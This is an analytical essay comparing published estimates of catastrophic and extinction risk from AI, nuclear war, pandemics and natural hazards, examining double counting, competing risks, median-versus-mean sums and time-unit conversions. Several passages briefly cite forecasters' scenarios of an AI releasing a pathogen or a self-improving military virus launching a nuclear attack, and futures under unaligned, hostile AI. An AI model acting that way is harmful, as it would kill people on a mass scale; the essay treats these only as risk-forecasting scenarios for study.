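If rapid AI progress made nuclear war more likely, anyone estimating the risks would have to decide whether to count the extra wars under AI, nuclear weapons, both or neither. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI raises the same problem. The choice affects how dangerous each cause looks, but not how many people die.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, describes a hypothetical great-power war in the 2030s in which biological, nuclear and automated weapons kill at least 600 million people. A table of risks could count that war in three rows, one for each type of weapon. But the XPT's table of catastrophes might not include it, because 600 million is less than a tenth of humanity.

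### What XPT forecasters counted under AI

Forecasters in the XPT estimated how likely AI was to "cause human extinction" or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They read "cause" broadly. In the team summaries Hadshar quotes, one team reported that many members had thought of a "super pathogen" that an AI develops or releases, by accident or on purpose. A member of another team expected AI to make nuclear war more likely, because armed forces adopt new technology without understanding it. A third team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and then launches a nuclear attack.

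The XPT's nuclear question also covered the same attack. It included deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the previous year, regardless of who or what fired them. A forecaster who followed the wording of both questions would therefore have counted an AI-started nuclear war twice.

Superforecasters' median forecasts were a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI and a 0.01% chance of extinction by engineered pathogens. If the second figure included every pathogen that an AI might release, pathogens could be involved in at most about 3% of extinctions by AI. That is a small share for a method that several teams mentioned, so some forecasters probably counted such pathogens only under AI rather than under both causes. The medians come from separate surveys, however, so they can't confirm this.

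Ord's table has less overlap because its AI row covers only unaligned systems. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a virus, the deaths would presumably count under engineered pandemics. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* makes the same distinction but studies disasters caused mainly by human decisions. Adding its scenarios to Ord's AI row would count some pandemics twice in the table's total.

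### An epidemic with and without AI

Figures in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* show how much the choice of row can matter. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

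Only the difference of 1.2 percentage points could be counted in a different row. The AI row in the next table includes only this route to disaster.

| Where the extra epidemics go | Human-caused epidemics, per year | AI, per year | Sum of the two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under epidemics | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Under AI | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Under both | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Under neither | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |

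In the last case, one specialist leaves out epidemics that depend on AI and another leaves out AI systems that do what their users want, so the sum is a fifth of the true risk. The safest solution is to give these epidemics their own row, which readers can add to either cause.

The 1.2 points represent epidemics that wouldn't happen without the new AI capability. A looser rule might count every epidemic whose makers used AI at all, even if they could have caused it without AI. The experts' answers may also not isolate the effect of this one capability, since an AI that passed the test would probably have become better at other things too.

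Safeguards also change AI's share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would reduce the increase over the 0.3% baseline from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

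*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a similar increase using a different method that combines historical cases with expert judgement. It estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI helps with planning attacks and raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

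### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this directly. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading LLMs without the usual safety classifiers.

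Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference that small could easily be chance. In the LLM group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the LLM group also got further through most procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

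This doesn't directly contradict the experts' fivefold increase, because laboratory success and epidemic risk are different quantities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how the two are related. If a future trial found a 25% success rate with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would slightly more than double the estimated risk.

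If equal proportional gains in laboratory success always raise the risk by the same proportion, a 1.4-fold gain would raise it by about a fifth and a 2.6-fold gain by about two-thirds. AI would account for roughly 17% of the epidemics in the first case and 40% in the second, whereas the experts' conditional forecast implies 80%.

The next table applies these shares to the XPT superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100. It assumes that their AI figure doesn't already include the epidemics being moved.

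| Share of engineered-pathogen risk moved to AI | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI divided by pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 0.80% | 2.7 |
| 17% | 2.27% | 0.66% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 2.45% | 0.48% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 2.77% | 0.16% | 17 |

The AI figure rises by at most 30% and stays below the 4% for nuclear weapons, but the pathogen figure can fall by four-fifths. When two risks overlap, attribution has a larger proportional effect on the smaller one, so explaining how the overlap is counted matters more for a low pandemic figure than for a high AI figure.

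These shares may not apply to the largest epidemics. The lone-attacker estimate of 0.85 extra percentage points a year comes with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million deaths per extra epidemic. That is far below the XPT's threshold of about 800 million deaths.

The trial also covers only novices and mid-2025 models, and newer models are considerably more capable. But the experts' 1.5% now looks too high for the capability they were asked about. The institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, later that year, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still only 0.3%, even though their definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results.

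The forecasters disagreed much more about the risk itself than about the effect of AI. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

### When one catastrophe prevents another

Figures for separate causes can fail to add up to the total risk even when the causes never combine. Extinction can happen only once, so each hazard reduces the chance that another will cause it. Such hazards are known as competing risks in survival analysis, the statistical study of how long people or machines last. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of a cancer that would otherwise have been fatal.

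Suppose that two independent hazards each have a constant rate and that either would give a 50% chance of extinction within a century if the other didn't exist. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the total risk is 75%. The hazards are equally likely to strike first, which gives each of them 37.5%. With hazard rates λ₁ and λ₂, the chance that the first hazard causes extinction within T years is

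λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × [1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T)].

Eliminating either hazard would lower the total risk from 75% to 50%, a reduction of 25 percentage points. A report could therefore correctly put the same hazard at 50% if it means the risk when nothing else could strike, 37.5% if it means the chance that this hazard strikes first, or 25% if it means the benefit of removing it. Only the 37.5% figures add up to the 75% total.

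For smaller risks, the three figures are nearly equal. If AI alone would give a 10% risk over a century and all other causes together 6.7%, roughly as in Ord's table, the figures for AI are 10%, 9.7% and 9.3%. No existing estimate is precise enough for that difference to matter.

Overlap between causes does matter for people who consider AI very dangerous. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of causing extinction within the next ten years and thinks that engineered pandemics, on their own, would have a 10% chance of doing so over the century. The chance that a pandemic causes extinction is then a little over 5%, because AI may cause it first. Two people who report 5% and 10% may therefore agree completely about pandemics.

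Unlike extinction, a catastrophe with survivors can be followed by another. A century can contain both a nuclear war and a pandemic that each kill a tenth of humanity, so their separate chances can add up to more than the chance of at least one of them happening.

### The XPT's totals

XPT participants forecast the total risk from all causes as a separate question, so their forecasts for individual causes can be checked against it. The next table compares the superforecasters' median total with the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes. Pathogen forecasts exist only for 2100, so they are in a separate column.

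| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100, with pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, sum of causes | 0.51% | 2.58% | 6.18% | 7.98% |
| Catastrophe, stated total | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 9.05% |
| Sum as a share of total | 60% | 67% | 68% | 88% |
| Extinction, sum of causes | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Extinction, stated total | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |
| Sum as a share of total | 15% | 14% | 46% | 47% |

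Double counting can't explain these gaps, because it would make the sums larger than the totals, and they are all smaller. If forecasters did count some disasters under two causes, the real gaps are wider than they look.

The most important explanation is that the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give one cause a 1% chance of ending humanity and two others a 0.01% chance each, but each forecaster picks a different cause as the most dangerous. Each puts the total at about 1.02%, so that is also the median total. The median for every cause is 0.01%, so the medians add up to only 0.03%.

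Means don't have this problem, provided that the same people answer every question consistently. Grilo's analysis, which includes the XPT's experts as well as its superforecasters, gives medians and means for the annual probability of extinction. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to about half of the median total. The means add up to 0.149% a year, or 90% of the mean total of 0.165%. Using means instead of medians therefore removes most of the gap. The comparison is slightly rough, because Grilo left out forecasts of exactly zero and the number of answers varied between questions.

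The remaining tenth has to cover pathogens and everything without a question of its own, such as a new kind of weapon or a danger nobody has thought of. The 2008 conference survey listed more causes, including nanotechnology. Its extinction medians add up to 16.6%, compared with a stated total of 19%. (That sum leaves out the separate 1% for nuclear wars, which the 4% for all wars already includes.)

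Some of the gap may also come from inconsistent forecasts. The superforecasters' extinction totals for the three dates are 0.01%, 0.3% and 1%, round numbers that few people can have reached by adding up causes. The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, so forecasters had no chance to reconcile them with their earlier totals.

The gaps between summed causes and stated totals make it risky to say what share of the danger comes from AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is 81% of the sum of the listed causes but 38% of the stated total. The share is 73% when calculated from Grilo's means. It is safer to calculate the share from means or to ask forecasters for it directly.

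### Risk factors

Some dangers hardly appear in a table of causes because they mostly make other disasters more likely. Ord calls these existential risk factors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, explain that a risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond, even though it may not threaten humanity's potential by itself. Their example is a war between great powers, which could lead governments to use nuclear or biological weapons or to develop worse ones.

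Ord's table has no row for great-power war. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 20% chance of happening this century and that total existential risk is 25% if it does. For the overall risk to equal Ord's 1 in 6, the risk without such a war must be 14.6%. Preventing the war would then lower existential risk by 2.1 percentage points, about twenty times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The table already includes those 2.1 points, spread over the rows for AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other causes.

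Ord has estimated both the direct and the total effect of climate change on existential risk. His table lists a 0.1% chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe. In an interview recorded in Aird's database, he guessed that a century without climate change would have between 0.1% and 1% less existential risk, because international tensions would ease and people now working on the climate could turn to other dangers. Aird notes that Ord may have meant a percentage of the total risk, but thinks percentage points more likely, because Ord called climate change somewhat larger as a risk factor than as a direct cause. On that reading, the top of Ord's range is ten times the direct risk in his table.

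AI can be a risk factor too, even if no AI system ever escapes human control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe an AI arms race that discourages safety precautions and makes armed conflict between states more likely. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor*, identify six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. None of this risk would appear in Ord's AI row. AI could also reduce other risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development, and an XPT team thought it might make a nuclear first strike either easier or harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately don't estimate the net effect.

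Past disasters suggest that combined causes are normal. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. Many had several causes. The worst epidemics struck people already weakened by famine, and political turmoil or changes in climate set off many of the epidemics and famines.

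The natural measure of a risk factor is how far total risk would fall without it, but these reductions don't add up to the total either. Removing one of the two independent 50% hazards lowers total risk from 75% to 50%, so the two reductions sum to only 50 percentage points. When a disaster needs two causes at once, the reductions sum to more than the total. Suppose one percentage point of existential risk comes from pathogens that people design with AI and would release only during a great-power war. Preventing the war would remove the whole point, and so would stopping AI from helping with the design, so adding the two reductions would count the same point twice.

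## The gap between AI and other risks on a common basis

The most reliable way to compare AI with another risk is to use forecasts from the same group for the same dates and outcome. Dividing one figure by the other then needs no conversion, and much of the group's general optimism or pessimism cancels out. This matters because the Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

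*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, covers several hazards, as do Ord, the XPT and the 2008 conference survey. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. This is close to Ord's existential catastrophe but probably narrower, because it seems to exclude a permanent dictatorship without a collapse. Their figures cover 100 years, except the one for climate change, which covers 200. They called the numbers placeholders and gave a range of 0 to 10% for AI.

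Aird's database lists their figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, the same as for natural pandemics. But Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives their total for biological risk as 0.01%, which can't be right if both parts are 0.0001%. The 0.0001% for synthetic biology looks like a copying error, so the table below uses 0.01%.

The XPT's specialists are AI experts for AI, nuclear experts for nuclear war and biorisk experts for pandemics. The 2008 figures are for at least a billion deaths or for extinction, converted to the period 2023 to 2100 by assuming a constant rate. A question mark means filling the cell would require a guess.

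| | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics | Other natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100** | | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.05% |
| XPT specialists | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.85% | ? |
| 2008 survey | 4.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 4.3% | ? |
| Ord | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
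| **Extinction by 2100** | | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% |
| XPT specialists | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% | ? |
| 2008 survey | 4.3% | 0.86% | 1.7% | 0.043% | ? |
| Ord | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **Existential catastrophe over 100 years** | | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| XPT specialists | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
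| 2008 survey | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Ord | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–10% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.00016% |

More than half the cells are question marks, but some of the missing values have limits. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so Ord's chance of extinction from nuclear war can't exceed his 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. His mass-death cells have no such limit, because mass death and permanent damage can each happen without the other.

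### AI compared with each other risk

The next table divides each source's AI figure by its figures for the other hazards.

| AI figure divided by the figure for: | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics | Other natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100** | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 43 |
| XPT specialists | 1.5 | 4 | 14 | ? |
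| 2008 survey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | ? |
| **Extinction by 2100** | | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | 5 | 38 | 210 | 88 |
| XPT specialists | 5.5 | 3 | 300 | ? |
| 2008 survey | 5 | 2.5 | 100 | ? |
| **Existential catastrophe over 100 years** | | | | |
| Ord | 100 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–2,000 | 0–1,000 | 0–100,000 | 0–60,000 |

In the three extinction rows, whose AI figures range from 0.38% to 4.3%, the risk from AI is about five times the risk from nuclear war, and Ord is the outlier. The specialists, the 2008 survey and Ord all put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics, with the superforecasters as the outlier.

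The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird warns that people who publish such estimates have often seen one another's figures and talked to one another. For example, the report by Pamlin and Armstrong credits Ord, Sandberg and Snyder-Beattie. The specialists' ratios also compare the views of different professions.

The superforecasters' ratio of 38 is the least stable number in the table. According to Williams, they had also estimated the risk from engineered pathogens before the tournament, and their median then was about ten times as high. Using that earlier figure of about 0.1% would lower the ratio to about 4, close to everyone else's. The later estimate may be better because the superforecasters had by then spent months thinking about catastrophes, but they had not debated this question.

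The biorisk experts' 1% has problems too. Fourteen of them answered before the tournament and only seven afterwards. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, both for states and for non-state groups. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks in total, yet gave a probability of extinction a hundred times lower than the experts did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

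Williams adds that every group in the XPT considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But the specialists' medians for extinction come to 1.01% for all pathogens, more than the 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is too wide to give a useful ratio. At the low end AI poses no risk, and at the high end it poses 2,000 times as much risk as nuclear war. The midpoint is 5%, but they never gave that as their estimate. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, had suggested much higher figures in a 2014 interview. Aird records them as a 33%, 40% or 50% chance that humanity does not survive AI, with no time horizon. The difference could reflect the lack of a time horizon, an assumption that superintelligent AI gets built, or his co-author's views.

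The most secure result for extinction is that AI ranks above natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, used the survival of the whole genus *Homo* to put natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, a tighter ceiling than the ones discussed earlier. Over 78 years, that is 0.009%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about 42 times this ceiling, and the 0.088% from the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers is ten times the ceiling. Anyone who accepts any of these medians must rank AI above natural hazards as an extinction risk, though someone could still reject the AI figures altogether.

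### Do Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios?

Hadshar writes that superforecasters put extinction risk from AI roughly an order of magnitude above the risk from nuclear weapons, and nuclear risk an order of magnitude above natural risk. Hadshar adds that Ord agrees with them on these ratios but not on the absolute size of the risks.

The remark holds for nuclear and natural risk. The superforecasters' nuclear figure for 2100 is 17 times their natural one, and Ord's is ten times his. It does not hold for AI and nuclear war, where the superforecasters' AI figure is 5 times their nuclear one and Ord's is 100 times his.

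The absolute figures in the next table show where the difference comes from. The table restates Ord's estimates for 78 years, the XPT's period, assuming a constant rate of risk.

| | Ord, existential catastrophe, 78 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord divided by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9% | 0.38% | 21 |
| Nuclear war | 0.078% | 0.074% | 1.05 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.6% | 0.01% | 260 |
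| Natural pandemics | 0.0078% | 0.0018% | 4.3 |
| Other natural hazards | 0.0078% | 0.0043% | 1.8 |

Ord and the superforecasters give almost the same figure for nuclear war, so nearly all of the twentyfold difference in their AI-to-nuclear ratios comes from their AI figures. They disagree most about engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war 7.4 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Grilo pointed out this reversal in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results.

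The different outcomes could in principle explain the AI gap, since Ord also counts futures in which people survive under hostile AI. If the superforecasters' nuclear figure stays at 0.074% when unrecoverable collapse is included, they would have to give AI a 7.4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe to reach Ord's AI-to-nuclear ratio of 100, and expect survivors in about 19 out of 20 cases. But 7.4% is close to Ord's 7.9%, so a conversion that made the ratios agree would also remove most of the disagreement about size, and Hadshar's description would still be wrong.

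### Pandemic estimates without an AI figure

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the existential risk from engineered pathogens in three ways. One uses the 2008 survey, and the other two produce annual figures far below Ord's.

Their laboratory model starts from an earlier study of research that makes viruses more dangerous. That study estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed the United States does a quarter of the relevant research, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of such a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would become an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

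The remaining model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern gives a 0.0014% chance that any one attack kills more than five billion people. The model combines this figure with an assumed rate of one attack a year and an assumed 10% chance that the survivors of such an attack die out. For war, it combines a similar pattern with an assumed rate of one new war every two years and an assumed 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in a war of that size.

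| Model | Annual | Per century | Ord's 3.3% divided by the century figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pathogens, low | 0.0000016% | 0.00016% | 21,000 |
| Laboratory pathogens, high | 0.00008% | 0.008% | 420 |
| Bioterrorism | 0.00014% | 0.014% | 240 |
| Biological warfare | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 670 |

The conversion assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful here. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons. Ord's figure includes that technology. A good part of the gap may therefore come from an unstated assumption that biotechnology stays roughly as it was.

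It is also unclear which outcome they mean. They define existential risk as human extinction, but the one in 10,000 figure also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Aird's database gives the annual range for the laboratory model as 0.0000016% to 0.008%, but 0.008% is the upper figure for a century. Compounding it as an annual rate would give 0.8% per century, which is about a quarter of Ord's estimate rather than less than a four-hundredth.

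Millett and Snyder-Beattie give no estimate for AI, so their figures alone don't yield a ratio of AI risk to biological risk. Dividing Ord's 10% for AI by their 0.014% for bioterrorism gives about 700, but much of that reflects the difference between his estimate of pandemic risk and theirs.

### Grilo's harmonisation and the Metaculus questions

The restated 2008 figures in the table follow a calculation by Grilo, who counted 91 years in the survey's period and 78 in the new one. The survey's 5% for extinction by AI becomes 4.3% and its 1% for nuclear war becomes 0.86%, so the ratio between them stays at 5.

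Grilo also made separate estimates to compare with the survey and Ord's table. Grilo took Metaculus forecasts of the chance that each hazard will kill more than 10% or 95% of people this century, and combined them with Luisa Rodriguez's guesses about the chance that the survivors would die out. The resulting chance of extinction is 2.84% from AI, 0.30% from nuclear war and 0.22% from synthetic biology.

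To compare these with Ord's figures, Grilo divided each set by its own total. AI makes up 67% of Grilo's total and 60% of Ord's. Nuclear war makes up 7% of Grilo's and 0.6% of Ord's, while synthetic biology makes up 5% of Grilo's and 20% of Ord's. Using shares removes any difference in overall pessimism, but not the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe. Ord's nuclear figure again looks low relative to the rest.

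In the Metaculus forecasts behind this calculation, as in the XPT and the 2008 survey, the risk from AI is larger relative to that from nuclear war at higher death tolls. The forecasts imply that AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology each have a 9.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity. The chances of killing more than 95% are 7.2% for AI, 0.38% for nuclear war and 0.86% for synthetic biology, which makes AI 19 times as likely as nuclear war to cause that many deaths.

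But the forecasts contradict one another. Forecasters on the same site gave a 4.2% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity to any cause, which is less than the 7.2% for AI alone. Combining the forecasts for the separate hazards as if the hazards were independent gives 10.3%.

Other Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile. At one point the site gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while other questions implied a 12.2% chance of losing more than 95% of people by then. Weighting forecasters by their track records lowered the second figure to 3.7%. The extinction forecast would be consistent with either estimate if only 2.5% to 8% of such disasters also killed the survivors, but Rodriguez's guesses put that chance at 25% to 55%. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful with a question about extinction, since nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

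Metaculus therefore can't provide a single AI-to-nuclear ratio for the common table. Asking the same forecasters about every hazard and threshold in one sitting would be safer, because they could see when they had given a part a higher probability than the whole.

### Recent estimates of AI's share

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophe risk to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. By their estimates, AI is about twice as likely as all other causes combined to kill a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid, and less than half as likely if it is slow.

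The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the 2022 XPT gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The AI experts' median of 12% for AI catastrophe is 60% of that 20%, close to the panel's ratio for rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2.13% is 24% of their own total for catastrophe, close to the panel's ratio for slow progress. Shares calculated from medians are unreliable, but the similarity fits the idea that much of the disagreement in 2022 was about how soon very capable AI would arrive.

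### How much each correction matters

The corrections differ greatly in size. The table ranks them by how much they can change a single published figure, and gives each one's effect on the AI-to-nuclear ratio when both risks get the same correction.

| Change of basis | Change in one figure | Change in AI-to-nuclear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years instead of 74, constant rate | Up to 1.35 times | Almost none |
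| Assuming AGI by 2070, XPT extinction forecasts | 3 to 4.4 times | ? |
| More than 10% dead instead of extinction, XPT | 3 to 80 times for human-made causes | 3.6 to 10 times |
| A century instead of one year, constant rate | Up to 100 times | Almost none for small risks |

In the table, the death-toll factor is lowest for engineered pandemics among biorisk experts and highest for the same hazard among superforecasters. It is 4 to 6 for AI and 15 to 54 for nuclear weapons. The factor for natural pandemics is well above the table's range. The superforecasters' figure for a natural pandemic catastrophe is about 560 times their figure for extinction, so the choice of threshold matters more than mistaking a risk per year for a risk per century.

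Mismatched time units are easy to correct, but a comparison misleads when only one side is corrected. Aird's database lists Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war near a figure of about 0.29% from Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters. Denkenberger's figure is the share of humanity's future potential lost for each year of exposure to the risk of full-scale nuclear war, while Ord's covers a century. Compounded at a constant rate, Denkenberger's figure comes to 25% over a century, which is 250 times Ord's figure and more than Ord gives AI. The comparison is still rough because Denkenberger's figure is an expected loss, not a probability of existential catastrophe.

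A misplaced percent sign can distort a comparison just as much. Aird records James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI, made in reply to Ord, as 0.05% over 100 years, but Hadshar's table lists it as 0.0005%. Someone probably added a percent sign to the proportion 0.0005, which made an already sceptical estimate a hundred times lower.

The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war reverses between mass death and extinction. Converting the figures to common units can't resolve this, so readers have to decide which outcome they care about.

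### The disagreement that remains

The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk ranges from about 0.5 to 100 across the two XPT groups and Ord's table, a spread of about 190 times. Changing the outcome from mass death to extinction multiplies the superforecasters' ratio by 9.6. Changing it from extinction to existential catastrophe might double the ratio again, if Christiano's split between death and survival under AI applies to their forecasts and 1% of nuclear collapses are permanent. Ord's ratio would still be about 9.6 times theirs.

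Different outcome definitions thus account for a bit more than half of the spread on a logarithmic scale, and disagreement accounts for the rest. The doubling in the middle is a guess, and a larger factor would reduce the share due to disagreement. Time horizons contribute almost nothing, because each source uses the same dates for AI and nuclear war.

In some cases, estimates clearly disagree despite their different definitions. The XPT's nuclear experts gave a median 0.55% chance of extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100, while Ord gave 0.1% for any existential catastrophe through nuclear war over a longer period. Because Ord's figure already includes extinction by 2100, the experts' median is at least 5.5 times his probability for that outcome.

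Natural pandemics are a similar case. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares the 2008 survey's 0.05% for extinction with Ord's 0.01%, and notes that Ord's definition is slightly broader. A broader definition should make his figure higher, so the difference in definitions can't explain why it is five times lower.

For AI, Ord's figure is both broader and higher than the superforecasters', so the gap between the two doesn't prove that they disagree. The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from within the XPT, where everyone answered the same questions. The specialists' median extinction estimates are eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and a hundred times for engineered pathogens.

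Individual answers differ even more than the medians. In Grilo's count of the XPT's extinction forecasts, six superforecasters gave exactly zero for AI and eight gave exactly zero for nuclear weapons. A zero stays zero when converted to another time horizon, and the AI-to-nuclear ratio is undefined for anyone who gave zero for nuclear weapons.

The forecasters' records don't yet show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Anyone who wants a single figure for AI still has to choose between 0.38% and 3%, or decide how to weight them.
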